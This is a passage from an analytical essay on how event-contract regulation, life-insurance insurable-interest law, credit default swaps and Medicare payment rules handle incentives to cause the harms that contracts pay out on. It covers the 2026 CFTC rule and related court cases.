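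In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a rule that follows the judge's reading. A contract would involve an activity if it settles on something that happens in that activity, or on the extent to which it happens. A contract on whether somebody kills a foreign head of state would therefore involve assassination, but one on whether Nicolás Maduro loses an election would not.

If this definition were the only rule, an exchange could easily get around it by renaming "leader killed" as "leader out of office" and taking much the same bets. The CFTC therefore added a principle for outcomes that sound neutral. If terrorism, war or assassination could bring about an outcome, the contract counts as involving that activity unless its terms exclude that cause. By this standard, Polymarket's Khamenei contract would have involved assassination if a CFTC-registered exchange had listed it.

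The proposal illustrates both parts with examples. The last column of this table is not the CFTC's, and follows from the settlement arithmetic earlier.

| What the contract settles on | Does it involve a listed activity? | How violence could still make a bet pay |
|---|---|---|
| Maduro is out of office by a certain date | Yes, assassination | Killing Maduro makes "yes" win |
| Maduro leaves through an election, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated deal or natural death | No | Killing Maduro makes "no" win |
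| Iran's uranium enrichment sites still work on a certain date | Yes, war | Bombing the sites makes "no" win |
| Iran demolishes the sites by government order or under a diplomatic deal | No | Bombing the sites first makes "no" win |
| Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz | Yes, war | Starting the conflict makes "yes" win |
| A certain volume of crude oil passes through the strait | No | Attacking tankers can reduce the volume |
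| Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, closes above $120 a barrel | No | Attacking oil supplies can raise the price |
| US airport authorities introduce stricter screening | No | Attacking an airport can lead to stricter screening |

The distinction between the Maduro and Brent contracts is harder to defend than it looks. War is one of the ways oil can rise above $120, so the neutral-outcome principle, read literally, would cover the Brent contract too. The CFTC avoids this by pointing to what settles the contract. The Brent contract settles on a price published by a futures exchange, and the contract on oil passing through Hormuz settles on a measurement of commercial shipping. But the number of Iran's enrichment sites still working can also be measured.

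A better explanation may be that the rule covers only contracts that violence can settle directly, without anything else having to happen first. Killing Maduro would by itself remove him from office, and a bomb can stop an enrichment site from working. An attack on a tanker only makes a high oil price more likely, because traders must still react and other producers might make up the shortfall.

That distinction would be workable, but it leaves some large gains in place, even from attacks that don't make payment certain. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if oil shipments through Hormuz fall below some level costs $0.10, and a militia commander expects an attack to raise the chance of payment to 60%. Buying 100,000 contracts costs $10,000 and returns $60,000 on average, a gain of $50,000.

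The airport example is more troubling because few people have any other way to bet on airport screening. Someone planning an attack can already buy oil futures, so banning the Brent contract would mostly move the trade. The futures markets the CFTC regulates had a notional value (the value of everything underlying the contracts) of around $31 trillion in 2025. If an airport screening contract traded at $0.05 and an attack made stricter screening nearly certain, almost the whole dollar would be profit. The CFTC exempts the contract because introducing screening is a lawful act by a government agency, which is true but doesn't change what an attacker could earn.

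### What redrafting a contract does to the gain

The CFTC's remedy for the Maduro contract is to list the ways of leaving office that count as "yes", so that "yes" no longer pays out if he is killed. But if somebody kills Maduro before he leaves peacefully, "no" pays out, because he can no longer leave in any of the listed ways.

This is the second settlement rule from the earlier theory. Under that rule, "no" holders gain most from a killing when a peaceful exit is close. The redraft would therefore turn a contract that rewards killing a secure leader into one that mainly rewards killing a leader who is about to leave peacefully.

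Last-price settlement avoids this problem when the last price is fair, but it fits the proposed definition awkwardly. Under Kalshi's clause, a death itself triggers settlement, so on a very literal reading, an assassination would determine the settlement, and the safer clause would fail a test that the redrafted contract passes. The CFTC presumably didn't intend that, since its principle is meant to keep violence from bringing about a qualifying outcome. A sentence in the rule accepting last-price settlement would remove the doubt.

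The list of peaceful exits also leaves the exchange with difficult decisions. The exchange would have to pay out on a natural death but not on a poisoning, so a killer who disguised the cause could still collect. A resignation counts even if the leader signed it after a threat, unless the exchange decides that the threat disqualifies it. A capture by foreign troops, like Maduro's in January 2026, isn't on the list, though a constitutional removal might follow. Kalshi's clause for Khamenei required less judgement because it applied to death from any cause.

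These decisions matter to traders as well as to anyone who might kill for a payout. PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, told the CFTC that settlement should rest on objective, verifiable data. Evidence of whether a leader is alive usually meets that standard, but evidence of why a leader died may not, especially if the same government controls the body and the announcement.

### Harms inside the United States, and prices the rule cannot reach

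The Vance contract shows a possible gap in the proposal. The CFTC generally reserves "assassination" for killings outside the United States, because a killing inside the country already counts as unlawful activity. This doesn't matter for a contract that settles directly on a murder. But the neutral-outcome principle names only terrorism, war and assassination, so read literally, it wouldn't cover a contract that pays because somebody kills the US president in Washington.

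Adding unlawful activity to the principle might rule out one of the CFTC's own examples of an acceptable contract, which is on whether a court convicts the financier Bernard Madoff of securities fraud. Such a conviction usually results from a fraud. Adding only killings, anywhere in the world, would cover the vice-president example without affecting the Madoff contract.

Congress limited this part of the Act to "excluded commodities", a category that includes many events and financial measures. According to the CFTC, a change in the price of crude oil isn't an excluded commodity. The Brent contract would therefore seem to fall outside this part of the Act even if "involve" had a much wider meaning, although the CFTC bases its explanation of the example only on that word.

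Changes in exchange rates belong to the category, but the CFTC thinks the law exempts them separately. The exemption refers to a section of the Act that doesn't exist, and the CFTC treats this as a drafting error, reading it as a reference to the section that lists currencies, interest rates and shares. On that reading, the speculator in the earlier example, who expected a killing to cut a currency's value by 15%, could use an event contract on the exchange rate, and this rule would not apply.

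The definition of excluded commodities also addresses the problem through an older condition, which covers some events only if they are "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. For most traders, rainfall and elections meet this condition. But an exchange has to decide whether to list a contract before it knows who will buy it, so it can't use the condition to identify a trader who could cause the outcome with a gun or a drone.

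### What the final rule kept

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026 (release 9334-26). *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule kept the settlement-based definition of "involve". The rule also added an appendix on how the CFTC will apply it. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so it can't bind exchanges before February 2027.

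The definition survived, but that doesn't settle how the final rule treats a contract like "Maduro out of office". In June, the CFTC put the definition in the proposed regulation itself, but put the neutral-outcome principle and the Maduro, Brent and Hormuz examples in the accompanying explanation. The final rule could therefore keep the definition without the principle or the examples. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes the approved test and its deadlines but mentions neither the principle nor the examples, and whether they survived remains unclear. If the principle was dropped, an exchange could again get around the rule easily, by arguing that leaving office is not an occurrence "in" an assassination.

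Before banning a contract that meets the definition, the CFTC must decide whether it is contrary to the public interest, weighing uses such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information, as CoinLab reports. This is a large change from the CFTC's 2024 proposal, which Gayed describes as a categorical ban on contracts involving a listed activity. CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges, noted in its comment that the CFTC would weigh the new factors contract by contract.

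The timing of a review may matter as much as the wording. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days, so a decision could come 100 days after trading starts. The CFTC acknowledges that contracts contrary to the public interest may trade in the meantime, because the law lets it ask an exchange to suspend them during the review but not require it to. A contract on whether a leader leaves office within a month could attract millions of dollars and settle before the CFTC decides.

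Under the June proposal, staff would send the exchange their concerns by day 15, and the exchange could answer with a redrafted contract by day 30. Exchanges might add many death clauses at this stage. If the CFTC made no decision by day 90, the contract could stay listed. The proposal would also let the CFTC review similar contracts together and issue one order covering them all, so it would not have to review a new version of the same contract every month. The first version could still trade until it expired.

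Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the Act and burdening themselves with excessive procedure. Parts of the June procedure lend some support to that complaint. The CFTC would have to produce written findings, weigh each relevant factor and justify any departure from its earlier decisions, all before the deadline, to block a contract, but it could let one continue by doing nothing.

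The CFTC defends these steps by arguing that a ban has serious consequences for the exchange and its traders, and that hearing the exchange's reply should lead to better decisions. This is reasonable for a contract on oil shipments, but less so for one on whether a named person will be alive next month, because a mistake that lasts 90 days could lead to a death.

### The case for a narrow test

Some people need protection against the events that a wide test would exclude. Suppose a shipping company would lose $2 million if traffic through Hormuz collapsed. It could buy contracts that pay $2 million in that case, whether the cause was war, an accident or a trade dispute. An exclusion for war would remove the protection in the case the company probably fears most. The CFTC says more generally that event contracts can hedge risks for which no traditional financial instrument exists.

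The same exclusion makes prices less informative, as last-price settlement does. A low price on the redrafted Maduro contract could mean either that Maduro was secure or that traders expected somebody to kill him first.

Exchanges also want to know in advance which contracts they can list. With the settlement test, a lawyer can usually tell by reading the contract, without estimating how a war affects oil prices. *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a summary by the law firm Katten, quotes the CFTC's expectation of "shorter review cycles, fewer scope-related disputes". The neutral-outcome principle provides less certainty, because somebody has to think of all the ways an outcome could happen, but that seems worth accepting for contracts where one of those ways is murder.

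The CFTC's argument for a narrow test is more persuasive as a legal argument than as one about incentives. The agency mainly disputes the 2012 order that blocked political contracts proposed by the exchange Nadex. That order treated trading in the contracts as a form of gambling. The CFTC now replies that, by the same logic, every event contract would count as gaming and none could count as war, since buying a contract is not an act of war.

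Both points answer the Nadex order well. But someone who wants a wide rule can accept them and still ask whether the event being traded would become more likely after a killing, which is a question about the event, as Judge Cobb's reading requires. The CFTC's other objection, that a wide inquiry would be vulnerable to arbitrary and inconsistent decisions, applies more directly to that question.

### The case for a wide test

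In early 2026, US senators wrote a letter asking for a rule that would also cover contracts that "correlate to" a death. The DEATH BETS Act, a bill in Congress, also uses wider wording than the CFTC's definition. Both proposals address a weakness in the settlement test, since Vance's contract could pay out because of a death without naming the person who had died.

"Correlate" is still the wrong word for the danger, as the farmer's rain insurance and the currency trade showed. The senators presumably meant contracts that would pay out because of a death, and a rule could be worded that way.

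The rule would still need a limit, because a president's death might raise the chance of almost anything in politics, from a new tax law to a late budget. If it covered every contract that a killing would make even one percentage point more likely to pay, it would cover much of a political exchange, and the CFTC would have to estimate effects that experts disagree about. A rule limited to contracts that a killing would make almost certain to pay would cover "Maduro out" and "Vance out" with little need for estimates. But it would miss the invented regime-change contract, where a killing made payment more likely but far from certain.

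Regulators have good reason to start with that narrower limit, because those contracts pay off most reliably and leave the least doubt about the cause. They could then limit how many of the uncertain contracts anyone can hold. If each person could hold only 1,000 regime-change contracts, the average gain would fall from $25,000 to $250. Like Hanson's cap, this works only if traders can't open extra accounts.

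Other commenters wanted a simpler ban. According to the CFTC, eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, asked for a categorical ban on contracts involving elections, war, military actions, terrorism and sports. The Pechanga Band of Indians, a tribal government, argued that the Act already bars contracts on the listed activities and that the old regulation should stay. By contrast, the trading firm Susquehanna wanted the CFTC to replace its automatic ban ("shall not") with a power to block particular contracts. The Coalition for Prediction Markets, an industry group, said that a categorical ban would go beyond the law.

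A categorical ban would be quick to apply and hard to argue with, which is a serious advantage when a contract may last only a few weeks. But a ban on "war" leaves open whether contracts on oil shipments through Hormuz count. Merkley's group would have removed discretion over contracts that clearly fall within a category, but the hardest cases are at its edge. Any US ban also governs only exchanges registered with the CFTC, so an offshore exchange could keep offering the original contract to customers abroad.

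One alternative is to restrict who may trade, for instance by requiring an insurable interest. In December 2020, an exchange called ErisX proposed a similar restriction for contracts on American football games, which only traders with a commercial connection to the games could buy. Bookmakers could have used the contracts to balance their books, and stadium owners to offset the cost of smaller crowds. The CFTC opened a review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts one day before the deadline. A commissioner later said that staff had already drafted an order prohibiting them.

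## Insurance and credit law: bans on wagers against other people's losses

Since 1774, life insurance has worked much like ErisX's proposal. A woman may insure her husband's life but a stranger may not, even though both policies would pay on the same death. Because the law restricts who may hold the contract, it rarely needs to restrict which events can trigger a payment.

### The insurable interest rule

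Insuring strangers' lives as a bet was once a popular pastime in England, as the Delaware Supreme Court recounts in *PHL Variable Insurance Company v. Price Dawe 2006 Insurance Trust* (2011). In response, Parliament condemned "a mischievous kind of gaming" in the *Life Assurance Act 1774*. The Act voids any policy on a life, "or on any other event or events whatsoever", if the person who benefits has no interest in that life or event. The policy must name that person, and the insurer may not pay more than the interest is worth. The Act exempts insurance on ships and goods.

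The limit on the payout matters most for incentives, as in the example of the house insured for twice its value. If a borrower owes a lender £500 and would leave nothing to repay it, a lender with a £500 policy gains nothing from the borrower's death.

This protection can end while the policy is still in force. William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806 owing money to his coachmakers, who had insured his life. His executors paid the debt with money from Parliament, and in Godsall v. Boldero (1807) a court refused to let the coachmakers collect on the policy as well. English judges abandoned that approach in 1854, holding in Dalby v. India and London Life that an interest on the day the policy begins is enough. Delaware's statute also requires an interest only on that day. A lender who keeps paying the premiums after the borrower has repaid the debt therefore gains the full £500 if the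 borrower dies.

Americans tried to get around the rule by having the insured person buy the policy. Henry Crosser, of Ohio, took out a $5,000 policy and assigned nine-tenths of it to an association that paid the premiums. After Crosser died, the association collected the money. In Warnock v. Davis (1882), the US Supreme Court let it keep only what it had spent, because such policies "have a tendency to create a desire for the event", meaning the insured person's death.

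The same court was more lenient in Grigsby v. Russell (1911). John Burchard needed money for an operation and sold his existing life insurance policy to a doctor, A. H. Grigsby, for $100. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that insuring a stranger creates "a sinister counter interest" in that person's death, but upheld the sale. He thought the danger was much greater when anyone can bet on any life they choose than when the owner of a genuine policy picks a buyer. A ban on sales would also have made the policy less valuable to Burchard, because he couldn't have sold it to raise money while he was alive.

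Burchard's consent distinguishes this case from an assassination market, but it covers only the first sale. Grigsby could have resold the policy to somebody Burchard had never met. Grigsby also stood to gain as much from Burchard's early death as a stranger who had bought the policy directly from the insurer. The rule limits how many such policies exist, but the holder of a resold policy still gains if the insured person dies early.

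### Murder for insurance, and payment withheld afterwards

In 1952 Earle Dennison, a nurse in Alabama, fatally poisoned her two-year-old niece by marriage, Shirley Weldon. Three companies had sold Dennison policies on the child's life. Alabama executed Dennison, and the child's father sued the insurers. In Liberty National v. Weldon (1957), the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a $75,000 award against them. It held that an insurer must take reasonable care not to sell a policy to someone without an insurable interest, because the policy may give that person a motive for murder.

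This makes the seller of the contract responsible for checking the buyer, which is sensible because the seller can refuse before anybody gets hurt. But buyers can lie, as Helen Golay and Olga Rutterschmidt did in Los Angeles when they insured two homeless men by posing as relatives or fiancées. They paid for the men's lodgings for about two years, after which an insurer usually can't contest false statements, and then killed them in staged hit-and-run accidents. They collected about $2.8 million before a jury convicted them in 2008.

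These cases prove that the danger is real, but court records can't show how many murders the rule has prevented, because they don't include the people whom insurers turned away.

The rule also doesn't protect people from a spouse or parent, who can legally insure a close relative. Delaware's statute recognises an interest "engendered by love and affection", on the assumption that a relative would lose more than money. When that assumption is wrong, the slayer rule stops a killer from collecting. The US Supreme Court applied it in New York Mutual Life v. Armstrong (1886), and most states now have a similar statute. The insurer usually pays the next person in line instead.

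Even with the slayer rule, a potential killer can expect to gain money if the killing might go unproven. A husband who sees a 30% chance that nobody will prove he killed his spouse can expect an average of $150,000 from a $500,000 policy on the spouse's life, leaving aside prison. A civil court can apply the rule without a criminal conviction, which lowers that chance. But if the rule applies, the payout may go to the killer's own child, and some of the money can then return to the same household.

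### Strangers with a trust in front of them

From about 2004, investors began pooling life insurance policies and selling shares in the pools. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, demand soon exceeded the supply of older people with large policies they no longer wanted, so promoters began creating new policies. The industry calls these stranger-originated life insurance, or STOLI.

An investor can't insure a stranger's life, but the stranger can set up a trust that takes out the policy, with a family member as the trust's beneficiary. The investor funds the premiums and later buys the policy or the family's interest in the trust. On paper, the stranger has simply insured their own life and then sold the policy, as Burchard did.

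The insurer Phoenix described such a scheme in the Price Dawe case. In March 2007 it issued a $9 million policy to a trust that Dawe had formed. Phoenix said that an investment company, GIII, had induced Dawe to take part and in May 2007 had paid $376,111 for the interest in the trust. The trust still owned the policy, so nobody sent Phoenix a change-of-ownership form. Phoenix began to investigate only after Dawe died in 2010 and it received two competing claims.

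The trust reasonably argued that Phoenix was too late to contest the policy, since Delaware requires every life policy to become incontestable after two years and Phoenix had waited more than three. The court held that a policy without an insurable interest is void from the beginning, so its incontestability clause never took effect.

The trust also pointed out that the statute lets people insure their own lives "for the benefit of any person" and has no requirement about what they intend to do with the policy. The court agreed that people may take out a policy intending to sell it at once, but only if they are the real buyers. If an investor uses someone as an instrument to get a policy, the investor has procured it, which the statute forbids. The court looks at who pays the premiums to determine who the real buyer is.

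Payment is much easier to check than intention. But investors could pass a payment test by lending the insured person the money for the premiums, particularly through a nonrecourse loan, which lets the lender take the policy but nothing else if the borrower doesn't repay. The Delaware Supreme Court later allowed these loans only if the insured person really pays the premiums and has a lawful insurance purpose.

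Other courts also look beyond a policy's paperwork. In a New Jersey case, investors paid the premiums on a $5 million policy through a trust and then became its trustees, according to the law firm Carlton Fields in *STOLI Policies Void in New Jersey*. The state's supreme court held such policies void. In July 2026, a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law likewise refused a $4 million payout (Mealey's, *8th Circuit Affirms Judgment For Life Insurer*, 2026). That policy was arranged by a broker whom prosecutors had accused of running a widespread STOLI scheme (InsuranceNewsNet, *Court sides with Ameritas in denying $4M STOLI payout to Wells Fargo*). Georgia's supreme court said in February that judges may consider the "totality of the relevant circumstances" in deciding who procured a policy (Mealey's, *Ga. High Court Answers State Law Certified Questions*, 2026).

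The South Dakota Supreme Court was more lenient in July 2026. Frank Garrett, a 78-year-old with $20–25 million, took out a $10 million policy in 2006 through a trust for his wife, using a nonrecourse loan. He surrendered the policy to the lender's successor in 2009, and the investor Viva bought it in 2014. After Garrett died in 2019, his estate argued that the policy had been STOLI from the start.

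The court let Viva keep the $10 million. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *South Dakota Supreme Court Upholds Life Settlement Investor's Right to Retain* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that the policy would originally have paid Garrett's wife. They conceded that much of the arrangement looked like a typical STOLI scheme, but Garrett had real reasons for wanting the insurance, and nobody had paid him to take part. The judges also noted that about 30 states had passed laws against STOLI and that South Dakota hadn't.

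The dispute was about how the policy began, which has little to do with what Viva stood to gain from Garrett's death. Viva spent over $4.4 million on premiums in about four years, so if Garrett had died a year earlier, it would have saved roughly $1.1 million and received the $10 million sooner. An investor holding a void policy has the same motive until a court declares it void. Looking to substance over form therefore discourages people from creating these policies, but it does not change the motive of someone who has bought a valid one.

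### Creditors who gain from a default

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee. If a named borrower defaults, the seller pays the buyer an amount usually equal to the face value of the debt minus what the debt is still worth. The buyer doesn't need to have lent the borrower anything. US law doesn't treat swaps as insurance, so the insurable interest rule doesn't apply.

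Suppose a company owes a creditor $100 and can't repay it. The creditor gets $70 if it agrees to a restructuring, but if it refuses, the company goes bankrupt and the creditor gets $40. Most credit default swaps on US companies pay out if the company goes bankrupt but not if it restructures its debt voluntarily.

| Share of the loan the swap covers | Creditor gets from restructuring | Creditor gets from bankruptcy |
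|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | $40 |
| 50% | $70 | $70 |
| 100% | $70 | $100 |
| 200% | $70 | $160 |

A creditor with more than 50% cover does better by refusing the restructuring. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black called such a lender an "empty creditor", because it can still vote on the company's future but no longer suffers if the company fails.

An insurable interest rule would stop the 200% swap but probably allow the 100% one, since the creditor is owed $100. But bankruptcy costs this creditor only $30 compared with restructuring, and the 100% swap pays $60, so the creditor would still gain from bankruptcy. To remove that gain, the rule would have to cap the payout at the loss caused by the harm itself. The same problem arises when a lender insures a nearly bankrupt borrower's life for the full debt.

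Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke modelled empty creditors in 2011 and found that swaps also have a benefit. A company that could repay $100 might claim it can repay only $50, knowing that an uninsured creditor would accept that rather than recover $40 in bankruptcy. An insured creditor can refuse, so the company has less reason to lie, and lenders become more willing to lend. But in the model creditors buy too much cover, even at fair prices, because it gives them more bargaining power. Some companies then go bankrupt when a restructuring would have left the company and its creditors better off overall.

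The best-known evidence comes from *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?* (2014), by Marti Subrahmanyam, Dragon Yongjun Tang and Sarah Qian Wang. They studied 901 North American companies on which credit default swaps traded at some time between June 1997 and April 2009, and compared them with similar companies that had none. The estimated probability of bankruptcy rose from 0.14% to 0.47% after swap trading began.

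Traders might start buying swaps on companies that look likely to fail. To deal with this, the researchers used data on how heavily each company's banks hedged against currency movements and how much capital those banks had. A bank that hedges one risk is more likely to hedge others, and its currency hedging shouldn't by itself bankrupt a particular borrower. The effect remained, but the method would still mislead if banks that hedge heavily also lend to riskier companies.

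The effect was stronger where more of the swaps excluded restructuring, as the empty-creditor argument predicts. But companies also acquired more creditors after trading began, and a larger group finds it harder to agree even if none of its members is insured. Mascia Bedendo, Lara Cathcart and Lina El-Jahel (2016) studied distressed US companies directly and found no evidence that swaps made them more likely to go bankrupt instead of reaching an agreement with creditors. Swaps probably make some companies riskier, but it is less clear that empty creditors are the main reason.

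### A default that was going to hurt only the insurers

In early 2018 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held swaps that would pay if the American homebuilder Hovnanian defaulted. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing on the condition that it skip an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds held by one of its own subsidiaries. Hovnanian also issued new bonds on terms so poor for investors that they would trade at a low price. A swap pays the face value minus the price of the cheapest eligible debt, so these bonds would have increased GSO's payout.

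Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued. The CFTC warned that manufactured defaults might count as market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May, but GSO and Solus settled before the grace period ran out, and Hovnanian then paid.

Here the event that triggered payment was no longer tied to the harm. Hovnanian would have gained cheap financing, its ordinary creditors would have lost nothing, and the sellers of the swaps would have borne the cost. Requiring GSO to own some Hovnanian debt would not have prevented the deal.

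In 2019 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association changed its standard definitions so that a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. It also limited the use of specially issued cheap bonds to raise the payout.

The new definition protects people who sell swaps but isn't designed to protect borrowers. To collect, a swap holder must now bring about, or wait for, a default that reflects real trouble. The telecoms company Windstream had just had a default that would count under the new definition too. Aurelius, a hedge fund that owned Windstream bonds and reportedly also held swaps, accused the company of breaking the bonds' terms in a 2015 deal. A judge agreed in February 2019, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

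Some borrowers have since tried to protect themselves by adding "net short" clauses to their loan agreements. Such a clause takes away a creditor's vote, or its right to declare a default, if the creditor stands to gain more from its swaps than it would lose on its loans. The swap remains legal, but its holder loses the power to cause the harm. These clauses are hard to enforce because the borrower can't see who holds which swaps and largely relies on what creditors declare.

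### The European Union's 70% test

During the euro area's debt crisis, several European governments complained that speculators were using swaps to bet on, and perhaps hasten, the default of weaker states. The EU responded with a version of the insurable interest rule. *Regulation (EU) No 236/2012* (2012) bans "uncovered" positions in swaps on a government's debt, which broadly means that people who enter into these swaps must have something to hedge.

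Owning the government's bonds is the obvious case. But a bank that lends to Italian companies could also lose a lot if Italy defaulted, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 918/2012* (2012) accepts other assets and liabilities in the same country if their value has moved with the price of the bonds. The holder can show this with a Pearson correlation of at least 70% over at least the previous 12 months of trading. Alternatively, the holder can show a "meaningful" correlation that reflects more than a temporary dependence. Some exposures pass automatically, including those to state-owned companies, local governments and firms that depend heavily on government contracts. (The UK kept a copy of the regulation after leaving the EU but has since revoked it.)

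A correlation of 70% means that movements in the bond price account for only 49% of the variance in the asset's price. Even a perfectly sized hedge would reduce the standard deviation of the asset's price movements by only about 29%, because the square root of the remaining 0.51 is about 0.71. The swap would also add some risk of its own.

The correlation figure also doesn't measure how much the holder would lose. A portfolio that always falls by 1% when Italian bonds fall by 10% has a correlation of 100% with them. The regulation therefore separately requires the swap to be proportionate to the exposure. For hedges that need regular adjustment, it also requires a calculation of how strongly one price responds to the other, which is a better guide to the remaining gain than the correlation is.

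Both calculations usually rely on data from a period in which no government defaulted. In an ordinary year, an Italian exporter's shares might follow government bonds closely because both respond to news about interest rates. But the shares might hold up fairly well in a default if most of the firm's customers are abroad. A fund could pass the test with those shares and still profit from the default.

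Still, correlation is better suited to the EU's purpose of finding people who would suffer from the harm than to the US senators' purpose of finding contracts that reward it. The farmer with the rain insurance would rightly pass such a test.

The exposure can shrink later, just as a borrower can repay an insured debt. If the holder sells the asset, the regulation requires the holder to replace it or reduce the swap. The holder doesn't have to do either if the asset only loses value. Suppose a fund hedges €10 million of Italian bank shares with a €10 million swap, and the shares then fall to €2 million. The swap still counts as covered. If Italy defaults and its bonds are worth 40% of face value, the swap pays €6 million. The fund can lose at most another €2 million on the shares, so it gains at least €4 million from the default.

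The rule also does little about empty creditors. Hardly any speculator can make a government default, but a large bondholder can vote against a deal that would have prevented the default. The regulation excludes outsiders, who have no vote, but it treats a bondholder with an equal amount of swaps as covered and so allows the position.

### Insurable interest for prediction markets

Macey and Enriques want American regulators to treat some event contracts as the 1774 Act treated bets on strangers' lives. They call a contract "corruption-prone" if its payoff depends on something a market participant can materially influence. Their examples include whether a named official resigns by a certain date, whether a website goes down and whether a power grid fails. Exchanges and the CFTC would presume such contracts should not trade. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as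 position limits or independent verification.

This has the same purpose as the insurable interest requirement but uses a different method. A life insurer checks whether each buyer has something to lose and refuses those who don't, whereas Macey and Enriques would keep the contract off the exchange for everyone.

They have a practical reason not to test each trader. In *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey cites research finding that about 3% of accounts make the prices accurate. These belong to skilled traders who process public information quickly and bet against other people's biases. Presumably, few of them would lose anything if the event occurred, so a true insurable interest test would exclude the traders who make the prices accurate.

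Macey and Enriques also argue that a ban would do little harm. All the outstanding contracts on Polymarket's US exchange and Kalshi come to less than $500 million, and traders' gains come entirely from other traders' losses. They see no need for a market on a baseball player's next pitch, but they would be more lenient where a contract has a serious use. For instance, they would allow bets on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, even though only twelve people make those decisions.

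Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk prefer to punish the person who rigs the event. In *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that existing laws on fraud and manipulation already cover most of the troubling conduct, and they worry that broad restrictions would catch traders who have simply done good research. One 21-year-old with a stopwatch listened to rehearsals of the national anthem outside the Super Bowl stadium and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on its length. Macey and Enriques would also let this trader keep the money, but they would probably refuse to list a contract on how long one singer takes.

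Punishment worked reasonably well against George Santos, a former congressman who bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading hints about his plans. The CFTC made him pay about $35,000 and banned him from trading for three years. Punishment would work less well against a pitcher who deliberately throws a ball instead of a strike, since pitchers often do that by accident. It adds least in the case of murder, because someone who isn't deterred by a life sentence is unlikely to be deterred by an additional charge of market manipulation.

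A harder problem for Macey and Enriques is that they apply their presumption inconsistently. They count a contract on an official's resignation as corruption-prone but consider one on regime change in Iran unproblematic, apparently because no one person normally controls whether a regime falls. But someone could kill a leader without having that control. Macey and Enriques accept that "sometimes complete outsiders" can cause a power cut, and outsiders can also cause a leader's death, so they should count in both cases.

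Banning a contract outright also denies it to people with a real loss to cover. A factory that would lose $1 million in a power cut might want to buy contracts that pay out if the grid fails. The 1774 approach would let the factory buy up to $1 million of cover but turn away a saboteur with no loss to cover. The listing ban would stop both from buying, unless the exchange persuaded the regulator that the contract's value for hedging outweighed the danger. Both could then buy it. For now the ban does the factory little harm, because it can go to an insurer, which will ask how much it could lose and pay no more than that.

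## Measured effects of ending payment for a harm in health care and social insurance

Natural experiments come closer than court records to measuring what a ban on paying for a harm prevents.

### Complications and hospital income

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, mostly pays hospitals a price per stay that depends on the patient's diagnoses. If it pays $10,000 for an operation and $14,000 when the patient also has a serious infection, a hospital that gives a patient an infection receives $4,000 more. Since October 2008, Medicare has ignored certain infections and other preventable conditions when setting the price, unless the patient already had them on arrival. Much of the research is on bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that run into a large vein) and urinary infections from bladder catheters.

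The extra $4,000 is a gain only if treating the infection costs less than that. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen and colleagues, 2013) examined 34,256 operations in 2010 at a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. In 1,820 of them, the patient had at least one major complication. The table gives the average contribution margin, which is the hospital's revenue minus the costs that vary with treatment.

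| Who pays | Margin without a complication | Margin with a complication |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $16,936 | $55,953 |
| Medicare | $1,880 | $3,629 |
| All patients | $7,642 | $15,726 |

After fixed costs, the hospitals lost an average of $6,422 per patient with a complication and earned an average of $1,013 per patient without one. Whether this margin or the contribution margin matters depends on how full the hospital is. A half-empty hospital has to pay for its building anyway, so preventing a complication could cost it the extra contribution margin, while a full hospital could give the bed to another patient.

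These figures are also averages for different patients. People who are already very ill probably have more complications and more expensive treatment, so preventing a complication might change the hospital's income by less than the table suggests.

The extra margin associated with a complication was about 22 times as large for a privately insured patient as for a Medicare patient. Medicare's nonpayment rule doesn't apply to private insurers. Better hygiene on a ward prevents complications in all its patients, so a hospital that improves hygiene could still lose income from its private patients.

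### What happened to infections

In *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (2012), Lee, Kleinman and colleagues followed infections at 398 hospitals or health systems from January 2006 to March 2011. They used infection surveillance records instead of bills, so a hospital couldn't change the results just by changing its billing codes. For comparison, they tracked pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the nonpayment rule did not target.

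All these infections were already becoming less common before October 2008, so Lee and colleagues tested whether infection rates departed from their earlier trends once the rule began. The resulting ratio, where 1 means no change, was 1.00 for central-line infections, 1.03 for urinary infections and 0.99 for the pneumonia. None differed significantly from 1.

Pneumonia didn't depart from its trend either, which suggests that the comparison wasn't hiding a general improvement in hospital cleanliness caused by the rule. A more serious limitation is that hospitals already reporting their infections may have been unusually careful, leaving less room for improvement. Lee similarly suggested that hospitals may have taken big steps to control infections in earlier years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare penalty fails to curb hospital-acquired infections*. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital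 Association responded by asking whether payment penalties were the right approach.

One likely reason for the result is that the rule cost hospitals little money. Medicare ignores the listed infection when it sets the payment, but other complications can still raise it. If a bloodstream infection damages the patient's kidneys, the hospital in the invented example may still receive $14,000 because of the kidney failure, a correlated outcome directly caused by the excluded infection.

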